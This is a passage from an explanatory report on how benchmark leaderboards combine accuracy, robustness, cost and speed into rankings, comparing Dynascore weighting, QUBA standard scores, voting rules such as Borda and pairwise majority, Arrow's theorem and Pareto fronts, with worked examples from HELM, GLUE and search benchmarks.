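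Dynascore = w_P × P + Σ w_M × M / AMRS_M

By default, performance gets half the weight and the other measures share the rest equally. Ma and colleagues chose this split because equal weights would favour useless models that are fast and small.

With A, B and C, and the robustness ratio as the only measure besides accuracy, there are two pairs. A and B differ by 19.4 ratio points and 4 accuracy points, a rate of 4.8 ratio points per accuracy point. B and C differ by 9.0 and 6, a rate of 1.5. The average rate is about 3.2, and the Dynascores are 56.6 for B, 55.5 for A and 55.0 for C. Adding D creates a third pair with a rate of only 0.06, because C and D have similar ratios but are 40 accuracy points apart. The average falls to 2.1, and the scores become 63.2 for B, 62.3 for C and 60.6 for A. B stays first in this case, but C moves ahead of A.

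Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Dynascores change as models join the leaderboard. They advise researchers never to quote a Dynascore without the dataset, the weights and the date.

### How much robustness counts in the Dynascore

Ma and colleagues' results table doesn't list the exchange rates, but readers can estimate them from its rounded figures. For language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), the table covers five large language models, a baseline that always gives the most common answer, and FastText, a simple and fast text classifier.

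| Neighbouring models | Difference in performance | Difference in robustness | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa and RoBERTa | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa and ALBERT | 1.78 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| ALBERT and T5 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.0 |
| T5 and BERT | 2.34 | 7.09 | 3.0 |
| BERT and the baseline | 32.41 | −33.62 | 1.0 |
| The baseline and FastText | 1.12 | 30.86 | 27.6 |

The average is about 6.5 robustness points per performance point. Most of it comes from the last pair, two models that nobody would use for this task. Without FastText, the average would be about 2.3, and robustness would count almost three times as much in every other model's score.

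The economic reasoning also fits these models badly. In five of the six pairs, the model with better performance is also more robust, so there is no trade-off to measure. For example, DeBERTa beats RoBERTa by 0.47 points of performance and 0.88 points of robustness. To estimate a trade-off anyway, Ma and colleagues assume that a model with RoBERTa's performance would be as useful as DeBERTa if it were 0.88 points more robust than DeBERTa. They offer no evidence that users would agree, and they say the estimates are better when the assumption isn't needed.

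The default weights reduce the effect of robustness further. With five measures, performance has a weight of 0.5 and robustness 0.125, so a model must gain about 26 points of robustness to make up for losing one point of performance. Performance contributes almost 35 of DeBERTa's 38.8 points, and robustness contributes about 1.5. The same calculation gives very different results for the other three tasks.

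| Task | Robustness points that make up for one performance point | Robustness's share of DeBERTa's Dynascore |
|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 26 | 1.5 of 38.8 |
| Hate speech detection | 12 | 3.3 of 48.3 |
| Question answering | 9 | 4.8 of 45.9 |
| Sentiment analysis | 4 | 9.1 of 71.3 |

These figures are approximate, but calculating DeBERTa's whole Dynascore this way gives a result within a point of the published value in every task. Ma and colleagues warn readers not to compare Dynascores between tasks, because the exchange rates differ. Going by the table, a user who leaves the weight on robustness at 12.5% in two tasks may also unintentionally value it six times as highly in one as in the other.

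A near-tie in performance between two models can also distort the rates, because the calculation divides by the gap between them. Ma and colleagues skip pairs whose gap is below a tiny threshold, and admit that a different threshold could change the ranking. In hate speech detection, T5 and BERT differ by 0.01 points after rounding. Skipping that pair gives a rate of about 3 robustness points per performance point, and including it gives about 22. The published scores fit the lower rate, so the platform apparently skipped the pair, but it would have included a pair with a slightly larger gap.

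With the default weights, the final ranking is close to the ranking by performance. The two are identical for language inference and question answering. In hate speech detection, BERT overtakes T5, which led by 0.01 points on performance. The only large reversal is in sentiment analysis, where the baseline that always gives the same answer ranks above FastText, even though FastText's performance is 17 points higher. The baseline has perfect scores for robustness and fairness.

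Dynabench has since moved from Facebook to MLCommons, the organisation behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, which formed a working group to develop the platform. Facebook Research's *Dynabench* page, which hosts the code, now directs contributors to MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page, its benchmarks for datasets and the algorithms that work on them run on Dynabench. It is unclear whether anyone still runs the Dynascore leaderboards.

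### QUBA's fixed scale

Hesse and colleagues rank their 326 image classifiers with a score called QUBA (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy). For each of nine qualities, they measure how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average, and then take a weighted average:

QUBA = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ, divided by Σ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's result on quality i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation over the collection, leaving out the top and bottom 10% of models. They reverse the sign of calibration error and model size, for which lower is better. Unlike in an ordinary standard score, μᵢ and σᵢ stay fixed when a new model is added. The new model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores, so it cannot reverse the order of two others the way D did.

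Accuracy, calibration, class balance and size each have a weight of 1. The three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, so that together they count as much as accuracy. Object focus (whether a model relies on the object rather than the background) and shape bias (whether it relies on the object's shape rather than its texture) have a weight of 1/2 each. The weights add up to 6, so accuracy and robustness each make up a sixth of the score. If each kind of robustness had a weight of 1, robustness would make up three eighths of the score.

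The table shows the top five and two popular models that rank much lower.

| Rank | Model | QUBA score | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 88 | 0.0039 | 87 |
| 2 | Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 85 | 0.0130 | 69 |
| 3 | ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 87 | 0.0023 | 88 |
| 4 | Hiera-B | 0.95 | 85 | 0.0130 | 51 |
| 5 | EfficientNet-B6 | 0.94 | 86 | 0.0048 | 43 |
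| 214 | ResNet50 | −0.31 | 76 | 0.0021 | 25 |
| 243 | CLIP-L/14 | −0.65 | 76 | 0.0110 | 427 |

ResNet50 does badly on robustness, keeping only 3% of its accuracy under attack and about half under corruption and in new domains. CLIP-L/14, a vision-language model, ranks even lower, at 243rd, although it keeps 32% of its accuracy under attack and all of it in new domains, more than any of the top five models in either case. Hesse and colleagues attribute its low rank to calibration and size. Size probably matters more, since the two Hiera models have slightly worse calibration than CLIP and still rank second and fourth. A buyer who had plenty of computing power and cared only about accuracy and robustness could not tell from CLIP's rank that it might be worth testing.

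Hesse and colleagues tested whether the ranking depended on which models they had collected. Five times, they drew 100 of the 326 models at random, recalculated the means and standard deviations, and ranked all 326 again. The average rank correlation between the rankings was 0.97, which they take as a sign of stability. That is fair for the list as a whole, but with 326 models, a correlation of 0.97 still allows a typical change of about 23 places. Third and fifth place are only 0.02 points apart, so their order could easily change. The test also provides little evidence about future models, because every sample came from the same collection.

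Hesse and colleagues then doubled the weight of one quality, or one group of qualities, at a time. Doubling robustness raises its share of the score from 17% to 29%. EVA02-B/14 came first under five of the weightings, and the top five changed little when accuracy, robustness, calibration, or object focus and shape bias counted double. Doubling class balance changed the list much more and moved the Hiera models into the top places. Someone who roughly agrees with the default weights can therefore treat the top five as a reasonable shortlist. Someone who gives a quality no weight, or ten times its default weight, would need to recalculate the scores.

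### Standard scores and unusual models

Ma and colleagues considered standard scores for Dynaboard but rejected them because they work badly when a few models have extreme values. In language inference, a baseline that always gives the same answer has an average standard score of 0.10, ahead of BERT (0.06) and T5 (−0.07). T5's memory use is as extreme as the baseline's poor performance, so the two roughly cancel out when the models are compared. In hate speech detection, the baseline finishes second, just ahead of DeBERTa, which has the best performance.

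This objection applies only partly to Hesse and colleagues' method. Dynaboard's standard scores came from seven or eight models per task, including some deliberately useless ones, so a single extreme value could distort the scale. One extreme model among Hesse and colleagues' 326 has much less effect, especially because their calculation leaves out the top and bottom tenth. They also have a reason not to average ranks, the obvious alternative, because that method ignores the size of the gaps between models and its results change whenever a model is added.

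But results can be skewed even with a large collection of models, as Hesse and colleagues' comparison with AutoAttack shows. Under their simpler attacks, the models keep 20% of their accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points. AutoAttack breaks nearly every model without adversarial training, so the average drops to 4% and the standard deviation to 3 points. Adversarially trained models still keep around 70%, which puts them more than 20 standard deviations above the average.

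The top five models under AutoAttack are all adversarially trained, and none was in the original top five. Their accuracy is between 73% and 77%, compared with 85% to 88% for the original top five. Adversarial robustness has only an eighteenth of the total weight, but by a rough calculation it contributes more than four fifths of each of these models' scores. The weights were unchanged, but the smaller standard deviation made each point of adversarial robustness worth almost four times as much.

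Hesse and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack isn't the most suitable test for their benchmark, and note that a user could restore the balance by changing the weights. That conclusion about AutoAttack doesn't follow from the ranking alone. AutoAttack may be the better measure of resistance to attack, and the problem may be the scale, which gives a quality more value when most models lack it. For a buyer, the value of resisting an attack depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, not on how much the other 325 models vary.

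### Who should set the weights

In Dynaboard, the people in charge of each task choose the datasets and the default weights. Ma and colleagues describe a user who changes the sentiment analysis defaults to split the weight between performance, speed and memory. FastText then rises to third place with 30.5 points, just behind RoBERTa with 30.8 and DeBERTa with 31.1. Its performance is 17 points below ALBERT's, but it runs about three times as fast and might suit someone programming a small device.

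Users are usually in the best position to set weights, because they know how much errors and delays will harm them. For accuracy and robustness, they can often estimate the weights instead of choosing them by preference. If all errors are equally harmful, the deployed-accuracy formula weights perturbed accuracy by the share of inputs that are noisy and clean accuracy by the share that are not. Two people who disagree about those weights can then check how common noise is.

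Leaving everything to users has drawbacks, though. Some have no idea what weights to choose and will keep the default. Developers can also search for the weights that put their own model first and advertise the result. A leaderboard therefore still needs published default weights. Its organisers should fix these and the scale before they see any results, so that nobody can suspect them of favouring a particular model. Under QUBA, changing the attack while keeping the same weights replaced the whole top five.

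Asking users for an exchange rate instead of a percentage would also help. "How many points of robustness would make up for losing one point of accuracy?" is harder to answer than "How important is robustness?", but the answer means the same thing on every leaderboard. Dynaboard's four tasks show that the meaning of a 12.5% weight varies from one leaderboard to another.

### Showing how the weights affect the order

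Organisers can also calculate the winner for every reasonable set of weights and publish the result as a map. Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022) do this for search systems in *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*. They use the Dynascore to combine accuracy, cost and response time, and plot which system wins for each combination of weights.

On MS MARCO, a widely used set of search queries, a small or medium version of ColBERTv2 usually wins when accuracy matters most. BT-SPLADE-L, which is cheaper to run, generally wins when cost and speed matter much more than accuracy. BM25, a much older method based on matching words, wins only when accuracy has almost no weight. A user can see from such a map that the main choice is between ColBERTv2 and BT-SPLADE-L.

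The winning system depended on the test data as well as the weights. The largest version of ColBERTv2 never won on MS MARCO, but it won most often on XOR-TyDi, a set of translated questions that the systems had not trained on. Santhanam and colleagues mapped each dataset separately and did not include robustness as a criterion. A user who looked only at the MS MARCO map would have ruled out the system that won most often on unfamiliar questions.

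With only two criteria, a small table can replace the map. The table below shows when each hypothetical model ranks first under min-max scaling without D, min-max scaling with D, and the exchange rate.

| Model | Weight on clean accuracy, without D | Weight on clean accuracy, with D | Ratio points worth one accuracy point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 0.63 | Above 0.89 | Above 4.8 |
| B | 0.35 to 0.63 | 0.71 to 0.89 | 1.5 to 4.8 |
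| C | Below 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.71 | 0.06 to 1.5 |
| D | – | Below 0.09 | Below 0.06 |

Adding D moves the boundaries between A, B and C a long way if the table states them as weights, but doesn't move them if the table states them as exchange rates. A buyer who considers one accuracy point worth two ratio points should prefer B with or without D.

The boundaries are only as precise as the test results. If the noise test used 1,000 images and the models' errors were independent, the boundary between B and C could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.3 ratio points, even if their clean accuracies were known exactly. The buyer with a rate of two would need a larger test to be confident that B is the better choice.

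## Combining criteria by ranks and votes

A weighted score requires deciding how much accuracy a given gain in robustness is worth, and few buyers could say. Some leaderboards avoid this decision by using each criterion only to rank the models, as a voter ranks candidates on a ballot, and combining the rankings with a voting rule. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vote'n'Rank* that the criteria then don't need a common scale, as they do when scores are added. One extreme score also can't stretch the scale used to compare the other models.

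The drawback of voting rules is that they ignore the size of a lead. C beats D by 40 points on clean images, but a voting rule counts this the same as a lead of a tenth of a point.

### Average rank, mean win rate and pairwise majority

The simplest rule averages each model's ranks. If there are m models and n criteria, and r_c is a model's rank on criterion c (1 for the best), then

average rank = (1/n) · Σ r_c

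The Borda count, which dates from 1781, gives a model one point for every rival it beats on each criterion:

Borda score = Σ (m − r_c)

Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over the criteria:

mean win rate = (1/n) · Σ (m − r_c) / (m − 1)

When there are no ties, all three depend only on the sum of a model's ranks, so they give the same order. HELM originally ranked language models by mean win rate. Gordienko and colleagues note that leaderboards increasingly use the Borda count, for example MTEB, a benchmark for models that convert text into lists of numbers.

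Pairwise majority takes two models at a time. A beats B if A does better on more criteria than B does.

| Model | Rank on clean accuracy | Rank on robustness ratio | Average rank | Borda score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Clean accuracy and the robustness ratio rank the four hypothetical models in opposite orders, so each model's ranks add up to 5 and all four tie. Pairwise majority voting also ties them, since each model in a pair wins on one criterion.

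Unequal weights break the tie, but they can produce only two orders. If clean accuracy has a weight of w and the ratio 1 − w, the weighted Borda scores are 3w for A, 1 + w for B, 2 − w for C and 3 − 3w for D. Any w above 0.5 gives the order A, B, C, D, and any w below 0.5 gives D, C, B, A. B can never win, although it was the best choice for a wide range of exchange rates. This is because B is slightly less accurate than A but much more robust, and ranks don't include the size of those differences.

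A third criterion also breaks the tie, but the final order then matches the order on that criterion, because the first two cancel out in every pair. This is true for both average rank and pairwise majority. If the third criterion is perturbed accuracy, the order is C, B, A, D. If the tester used speed instead and D were the fastest, D would come first even though it gets most images wrong. Adding perturbed accuracy also gives robustness two votes out of three, so the choice of criteria works as a set of weights.

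### A cycle and a reversal

With three criteria, pairwise majority voting can give contradictory results. Gordienko and colleagues found an example in HELM's results for formal logic, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model a leaderboard put first, another would beat it on two of the three criteria. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785. Average rank avoids the cycle here but leaves all three models tied, because each comes first, second and third once.

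Cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. This overstates the problem, because a subject counted if any three of the 22 models formed a cycle on any three of six metrics, which allows about 30,000 combinations per subject. In a separate test with fixed sets of three models and three metrics, pairwise majority gave a consistent order 98.3% of the time, although most of those sets included near-identical measures of accuracy. For a set of nine models, the rate was 80.0% with three metrics and 58.5% with four, partly because an even number of criteria can tie.

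Average rank gives each model a single number, so it can't produce a cycle. But adding a model can reverse the order of two others, as adding Llama-2 did with Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5 on the history questions. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude-3-Opus down a place on time. Such reversals occurred in 44 subjects, counting any swap among the 15 most accurate models after one model was added, not only swaps near the top.

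Min-max scaling has the same weakness, as D's effect on B and C showed, but pairwise majority does not. Llama-2's scores do not affect whether Claude-3-Opus beats GPT-3.5 on more criteria.

### Arrow's theorem

No voting rule avoids both problems without giving up something else. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates and at least two voters, no rule can meet a certain set of five conditions at once. The table lists these conditions, with models as the candidates and criteria as the voters.

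| Condition | Meaning | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings that the criteria could produce | Pairwise majority, used only where no cycle occurs |
| Social ordering | The result is one consistent order of all the models, possibly with ties | Pairwise majority |
| Weak Pareto | If A beats B on every criterion, A ranks above B | Alphabetical order |
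| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on which of the two is better on each criterion | Average rank |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion always decides the order | Ranking by clean accuracy alone |

A rule that satisfies independence looks at one pair of models at a time. If it also treats all models alike and all criteria alike, it must settle all three pairs in the formal logic example the same way, because the criteria split two to one on each pair. Siding with the majority gives a cycle, and siding with the minority gives the same cycle backwards, so the rule has to declare a tie whenever the criteria split two to one.

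But suppose X beats Y on two of three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and X beats Z on all three. The rule would tie X with Y and Y with Z, so X and Z would also tie, even though weak Pareto requires X to rank above Z. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that treat criteria unequally, so giving accuracy extra votes doesn't avoid the theorem.

The theorem applies only to rules that ignore the size of the scores. A weighted sum on fixed scales ranks models consistently, and adding a model doesn't change the order of the others, but it again requires deciding how much accuracy a given gain in robustness is worth.

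### Patterns of rankings that prevent cycles

Universal domain is the easiest condition to give up, because real criteria don't produce every possible combination of rankings. For example, larger models tend to be more accurate and slower. Gordienko and colleagues study three patterns under which pairwise majority can't form a cycle.

Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in one order such that, for every criterion, results get steadily worse in both directions from the best model. With three models, this means that at least one of them is not last on any criterion. One example comes from MMLU's questions on human aging.

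| Model | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7 | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4 | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2 | 0.380 | 1.013 |

A different model is best on each criterion, but GPT-4-0613 is never last. It beats each of the others on two criteria, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106-Preview on two, so the pairwise comparisons give a consistent order, with GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106-Preview third.

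A buyer might still reject this ranking. The most accurate model comes last, behind one whose accuracy is nine points lower, because the most accurate model takes a tenth of a second longer and its answers are about a hundredth of a byte longer. A consistent ranking can still be poor if some of the differences it is based on don't matter to anyone.

In the second pattern, group-separable rankings, any set of models can be split into two groups so that each criterion ranks one group entirely above the other. The higher group can differ between criteria. The hypothetical models fit this pattern when the criteria are clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and the robustness ratio. D ranks below the others on the first two and above them on the third, and A, B and C split in a similar way. The same rankings are also single-peaked along the line A, B, C, D, with peaks at A, C and D. With single-peaked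 rankings and an odd number of criteria, the model at the middle peak wins, which here is C.

The third pattern is near-consensus, where any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of models. A cycle needs more disagreement than that.

Near-consensus guarantees a consistent majority order for three or more criteria, and the other two patterns do so when the number of criteria is odd. In each case, pairwise majority also meets Arrow's remaining conditions. A buyer who cares more about one criterion can count its vote two or three times. This preserves single-peakedness and group separability, so the majority order stays consistent as long as the total number of votes is odd.

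### How often majorities are consistent

To see how common these patterns are, Gordienko and colleagues took 83 sets of three to nine models from HELM and ranked the models in each set on each of the 57 subjects. The table shows the results for three metrics, as a percentage of all combinations of model set, metrics and subject.

| Metrics | Single-peaked (%) | Group-separable (%) | Consistent majority order (%) |
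|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98 | 99.77 | 100.00 |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39 | 88.33 | 99.94 |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79 | 53.61 | 80.84 |

The first two rows are less impressive than they look. The four accuracy metrics are versions of the same test that differ only in how strictly an answer must match the correct one, so they naturally agree. When two of them are combined with one efficiency metric, they usually outvote it, and the result is close to a ranking by accuracy. The 80.84% in the last row better indicates what happens when criteria measure different things.

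The patterns are also rarest where a voting rule would be most useful. In 760 cases, accuracy, time and length each had a different best model, and only about a third of these cases fitted any of the three patterns. The patterns are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent order, so one may still exist without them. If a cycle occurs, one model may still beat all the others, or a small group may beat every model outside it and serve as a shortlist.

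Consistent orders also depend on which test questions are used. When the researchers redrew the questions at random and recalculated accuracy, time and length, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, and the whole order stayed the same in 75.6%.

None of the HELM tests included a robustness metric, so they can't show how often accuracy and robustness would give language models a consistent order. A smaller test on PMLB, a collection of tabular datasets, compares six classifiers on accuracy, robustness to altered features and robustness to altered labels. Only 17 of the 63 datasets fitted any of the patterns, but 51 had a consistent majority order, and in 60 one classifier beat all the others. In a comparison of seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time across 80 OpenML datasets, the corresponding numbers were 4, 40 and 61.

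In these two tests, robustness caused fewer problems than running time, perhaps because robustness is related to accuracy. But two of the three criteria on PMLB were kinds of robustness, so they could outvote accuracy whenever they agreed. It is still unclear whether tests with large language models or adversarial attacks would give similar results.

### Adding near-copies and training on the test

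A developer can exploit the fact that average rank depends on which models take part. Suppose a tester ranks the hypothetical models by clean and perturbed accuracy. A, B and C tie with an average rank of 2, and D is last with 4. A's developer then enters a copy of A that is one point worse on both criteria. The copy lands directly behind A on each, so A keeps its average of 2. But on clean accuracy the copy pushes B and C down a place, so their averages become 2.5 and A wins. B's or C's developer could win the same way.

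Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, warn about this trick and report a similar effect in HELM's results for 37 models. The top two, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the weaker Cohere Medium was included. They don't expect developers to game the leaderboard, but companies often release one model in several sizes with similar strengths, so the largest may collect extra wins by accident.

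Perlitz and colleagues also found that the leader depended heavily on HELM's choice of tests. They resampled the tests and estimated a 22% chance that two neighbouring models at the top would swap places. HELM grouped its datasets into scenarios and compared models on each one. When they counted every dataset separately, the chance fell to 14%.

Mean win rate is much harder to manipulate by training on the test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to rank it first when each task has one vote. They assumed that the model would then get a perfect score on those tasks and that its scores on the rest would not change.

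| Rule | MMLU, median number of subjects (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard, median number of tasks (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean is vulnerable because large gains on a few tasks can offset a deficit on all the others. A model that trails the leader by an average of 10 points over 57 subjects needs 570 more points in total to catch up, so gaining 50 points on each of 12 subjects would be enough. Mean win rate limits how much each subject can add to a model's score, since a model can do no better than beat every rival on it.

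The differences are smaller for models already near the top, which are most likely to gain from cheating. About three of the 22 models could reach first place under the mean by training on five or fewer MMLU subjects, compared with one under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, pairwise majority was slightly more resistant than mean win rate to such small-scale cheating. The results also provide little evidence about rankings with only two or three criteria, where coming first on one criterion already accounts for a large share of the vote.

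HELM's organisers first used mean win rate because the tests used different metrics. Gordienko and colleagues report that the organisers switched to the mean score for HELM Capabilities in 2025 because mean win rate depended on which models were included and was sensitive to small differences in scores. Under the mean score, adding models doesn't change the order of the existing ones, but developers can raise their result by training on a few tests more easily than they could under mean win rate. Which weakness matters more depends on whether developers find it easier to enter extra models or to train on the test data. If an organiser allows only one entry per developer, near-copies of a model are much less of a threat.

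### Other voting rules

Vote'n'Rank offers eight rules. The table shows each one applied to the hypothetical models, with clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and the robustness ratio as the criteria.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first places | A, C and D tie, B last |
| Borda | Gives equal steps in points from last place to first | C, B, A, D |
| Dowdall | Gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | C, A, D, B |
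| Threshold | Looks for the fewest last places, then breaks ties with the places above | C, B, A, D |
| Baldwin | Removes the model with the lowest Borda score, recalculates and repeats | C, B, A, D |
| Condorcet | Names the model that beats every other by pairwise majority, if there is one | C wins |
| Copeland | Subtracts the number of rivals a model loses to from the number it beats | C, B, A, D |
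| Minimax | Judges each model by its heaviest defeat | C first, the others tie |

C wins or shares first place under every rule, but B's position ranges from second to last. Plurality and Dowdall reward a model for ranking first on a criterion, so D's robustness ratio puts it above B, although B is far more accurate with and without noise. Borda and Threshold suit a buyer who wants a model with no serious weakness.

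Real leaderboards show similar differences. Rofin and colleagues applied five of the rules to two collections of language tasks, GLUE (30 systems) and SuperGLUE (22 systems). On GLUE, all five picked the same winner as the mean score. On SuperGLUE, Borda and Minimax agreed with the mean, but Plurality, Dowdall and Copeland picked a different winner. The rules also ranked GLUE's human baseline differently, placing it up to 13 places higher than the mean did. Plurality and Dowdall ranked it second because humans got the best score on several tasks.

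The researchers also tested stability by starting with two random models, adding the others one by one, and counting how often an addition affected the order of the first two. On GLUE, this happened about 8 times per run with Borda, 9 with Dowdall, and 3 with Copeland and Minimax, but never with the mean. Copeland and Minimax are based on pairwise majority, but they use each model's results against its other rivals to produce a full order, so they lose some of pairwise majority's independence from other models.

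More stable rules can also leave more systems tied. Minimax left 21 of the GLUE systems tied, and Plurality left 25 because it gives zero to any system that never ranks first. Rules like these can help pick a winner but are a poor way to order a whole leaderboard.

### Disagreement between criteria and stability

A combined order tends to be easier to upset when the rankings behind it disagree. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measure this across tasks. They define diversity as

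diversity = 1 − 12S / (n² (m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average rank total. Diversity is 0 if the models rank the same on every task and close to 1 if the rankings are random.

The same formula works for criteria. With clean accuracy and the robustness ratio, all four hypothetical models have a total of 5, so S is 0 and diversity is 1, the highest possible value. With clean and perturbed accuracy, the totals are 4, 4, 4 and 8. S is then 12 and diversity is 0.4, mainly because D ranks last on both.

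Zhang and Hardt compare diversity with sensitivity, the most that an irrelevant change can alter the final order. As the irrelevant change, they add models to leaderboards that combine ranks, and replace some of a task's labels with random ones in leaderboards that average scores. Replacing labels keeps the expected order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between their scores, so the task has less influence on the average.

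They measured diversity and sensitivity for seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, including HELM's robustness results. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. None did better than a mixture of two useless extremes, a benchmark that repeats a single task and one that ranks models at random.

This is an observation about existing benchmarks, not a theorem. Zhang and Hardt measure sensitivity by searching for the most damaging changes, so a leaderboard that scores badly may still keep its order after most ordinary additions. Organisers could get a stable order by choosing criteria that agree, but the second criterion would then add little information for buyers.

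### Estimating which model will win next

Average rank also doesn't show what its winner is best at. In *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, Painsky (2026) criticises average rank for treating the gap between first and fifth place the same as the gap between 21st and 25th, and calls the Borda count a heuristic without statistical guarantees. Painsky instead estimates the probability that each algorithm will rank first on the next dataset.

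The obvious estimate is the share of past datasets that the algorithm won. Painsky argues that second and lower places also carry information, and gives them some weight:

estimated chance of winning = (1/n) · Σ w_k × (number of times the algorithm came k-th)

The weights w_k add up to 1. In the simplest version, only first and second places count, and first places get a weight of 1 − 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of datasets. Painsky derives this value by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case error. A second version learns the weights from the results.

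One of the paper's examples has three algorithms and five datasets. The first algorithm wins once and comes second four times, while the second wins twice and comes third three times. The third algorithm must then have won twice, come second once and come third twice.

| Algorithm | Wins | Second places | Average rank | Share of wins | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
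| Second | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The first algorithm has the best average rank but the lowest estimated chance of winning. Someone entering a competition would choose the third, but a buyer who needs steady results under varied conditions might well prefer the first, which never came last.

Painsky assumes that the datasets are independent draws from one unchanging source. This may be reasonable for results from many hospitals if the next hospital resembles them. It is much less reasonable for accuracy, robustness and speed, which are not samples from a larger population of criteria. A tester could use the method to compare models across many noisy datasets, but would still have to decide how much weight to give the result relative to clean accuracy.

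## Reporting accuracy and robustness without a single order

Weighted scores and voting rules have to order or tie every pair of models, even when one model is better on clean images and the other on noisy ones. A tester can instead leave such pairs unranked and discard only the models that another model beats on both.

### The Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. On clean and perturbed accuracy, the front consists of A, B and C, because each step from A to B to C lowers clean accuracy and raises perturbed accuracy. All three beat D on both criteria, so a buyer can discard D without deciding how to weight the two criteria.

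If the tester uses the robustness ratio instead of perturbed accuracy, all four models are on the front, since D has the best ratio. This switch can add models to the front but never remove one, because perturbed accuracy is clean accuracy times the ratio. A model that dominates another on clean accuracy and the ratio therefore also dominates it on the two accuracies. The reverse does not always hold, since D is dominated on the two accuracies but not on clean accuracy and the ratio.

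The front can also include models that no weighted sum of the two accuracies would rank first. Suppose a model E, which no other model dominates, has 83% clean and 74.5% perturbed accuracy. E scores higher than B only if clean accuracy gets less than a seventh of the weight, and higher than C only if it gets more than a third. Both conditions can't hold at once, so E never ranks first, even though it has the highest clean accuracy of the models that meet a buyer's requirement of at least 74.5% under noise.

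### How the front grows

Santhanam and colleagues measured the accuracy of six search systems on familiar questions (MS MARCO) and unfamiliar ones (XOR-TyDi). The accuracy score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the first relevant passage is nearer the top of the results. The last three columns are for the unfamiliar questions, with costs for a machine running one processor thread.

| System | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Cost per million questions ($) | Response time, 1 thread (ms) | Response time, 16 threads (ms) |
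|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.7 | 26.3 | 3.45 | 37 | 36 |
| DPR | 31.7 | 16.9 | 19.29 | 208 | 84 |
| BT-SPLADE-L | 38.0 | 43.5 | 6.49 | 70 | 43 |
| ColBERTv2-S | 39.4 | 41.8 | 31.84 | 343 | 83 |
| ColBERTv2-M | 39.7 | 45.4 | 71.56 | 771 | 110 |
| ColBERTv2-L | 39.7 | 47.4 | 102.74 | 1,107 | 165 |

On the two accuracy scores alone, ColBERTv2-L dominates every other system, so it is the only one on the Pareto front. Adding cost as a third criterion puts every other system on the front except DPR, which is less accurate and more expensive than BT-SPLADE-L.

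Unless models tie exactly, a new criterion can add models to the Pareto front but never removes any. If the d criteria are independent, the chance that one of two models dominates the other is 2/2^d, which halves with each added criterion. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) describes this as a loss of discriminative power.

The expected size of the front follows from a short argument. Sort n models by one criterion, best first. With two criteria, the k-th model is on the front only if it has the best second score among the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected size is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The same reasoning gives the size for d criteria from the size for d − 1:

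M_d(n) = Σ M_{d−1}(k) / k, summed over k from 1 to n, with M_1(k) = 1

| Independent criteria | Expected number of 20 models on the front |
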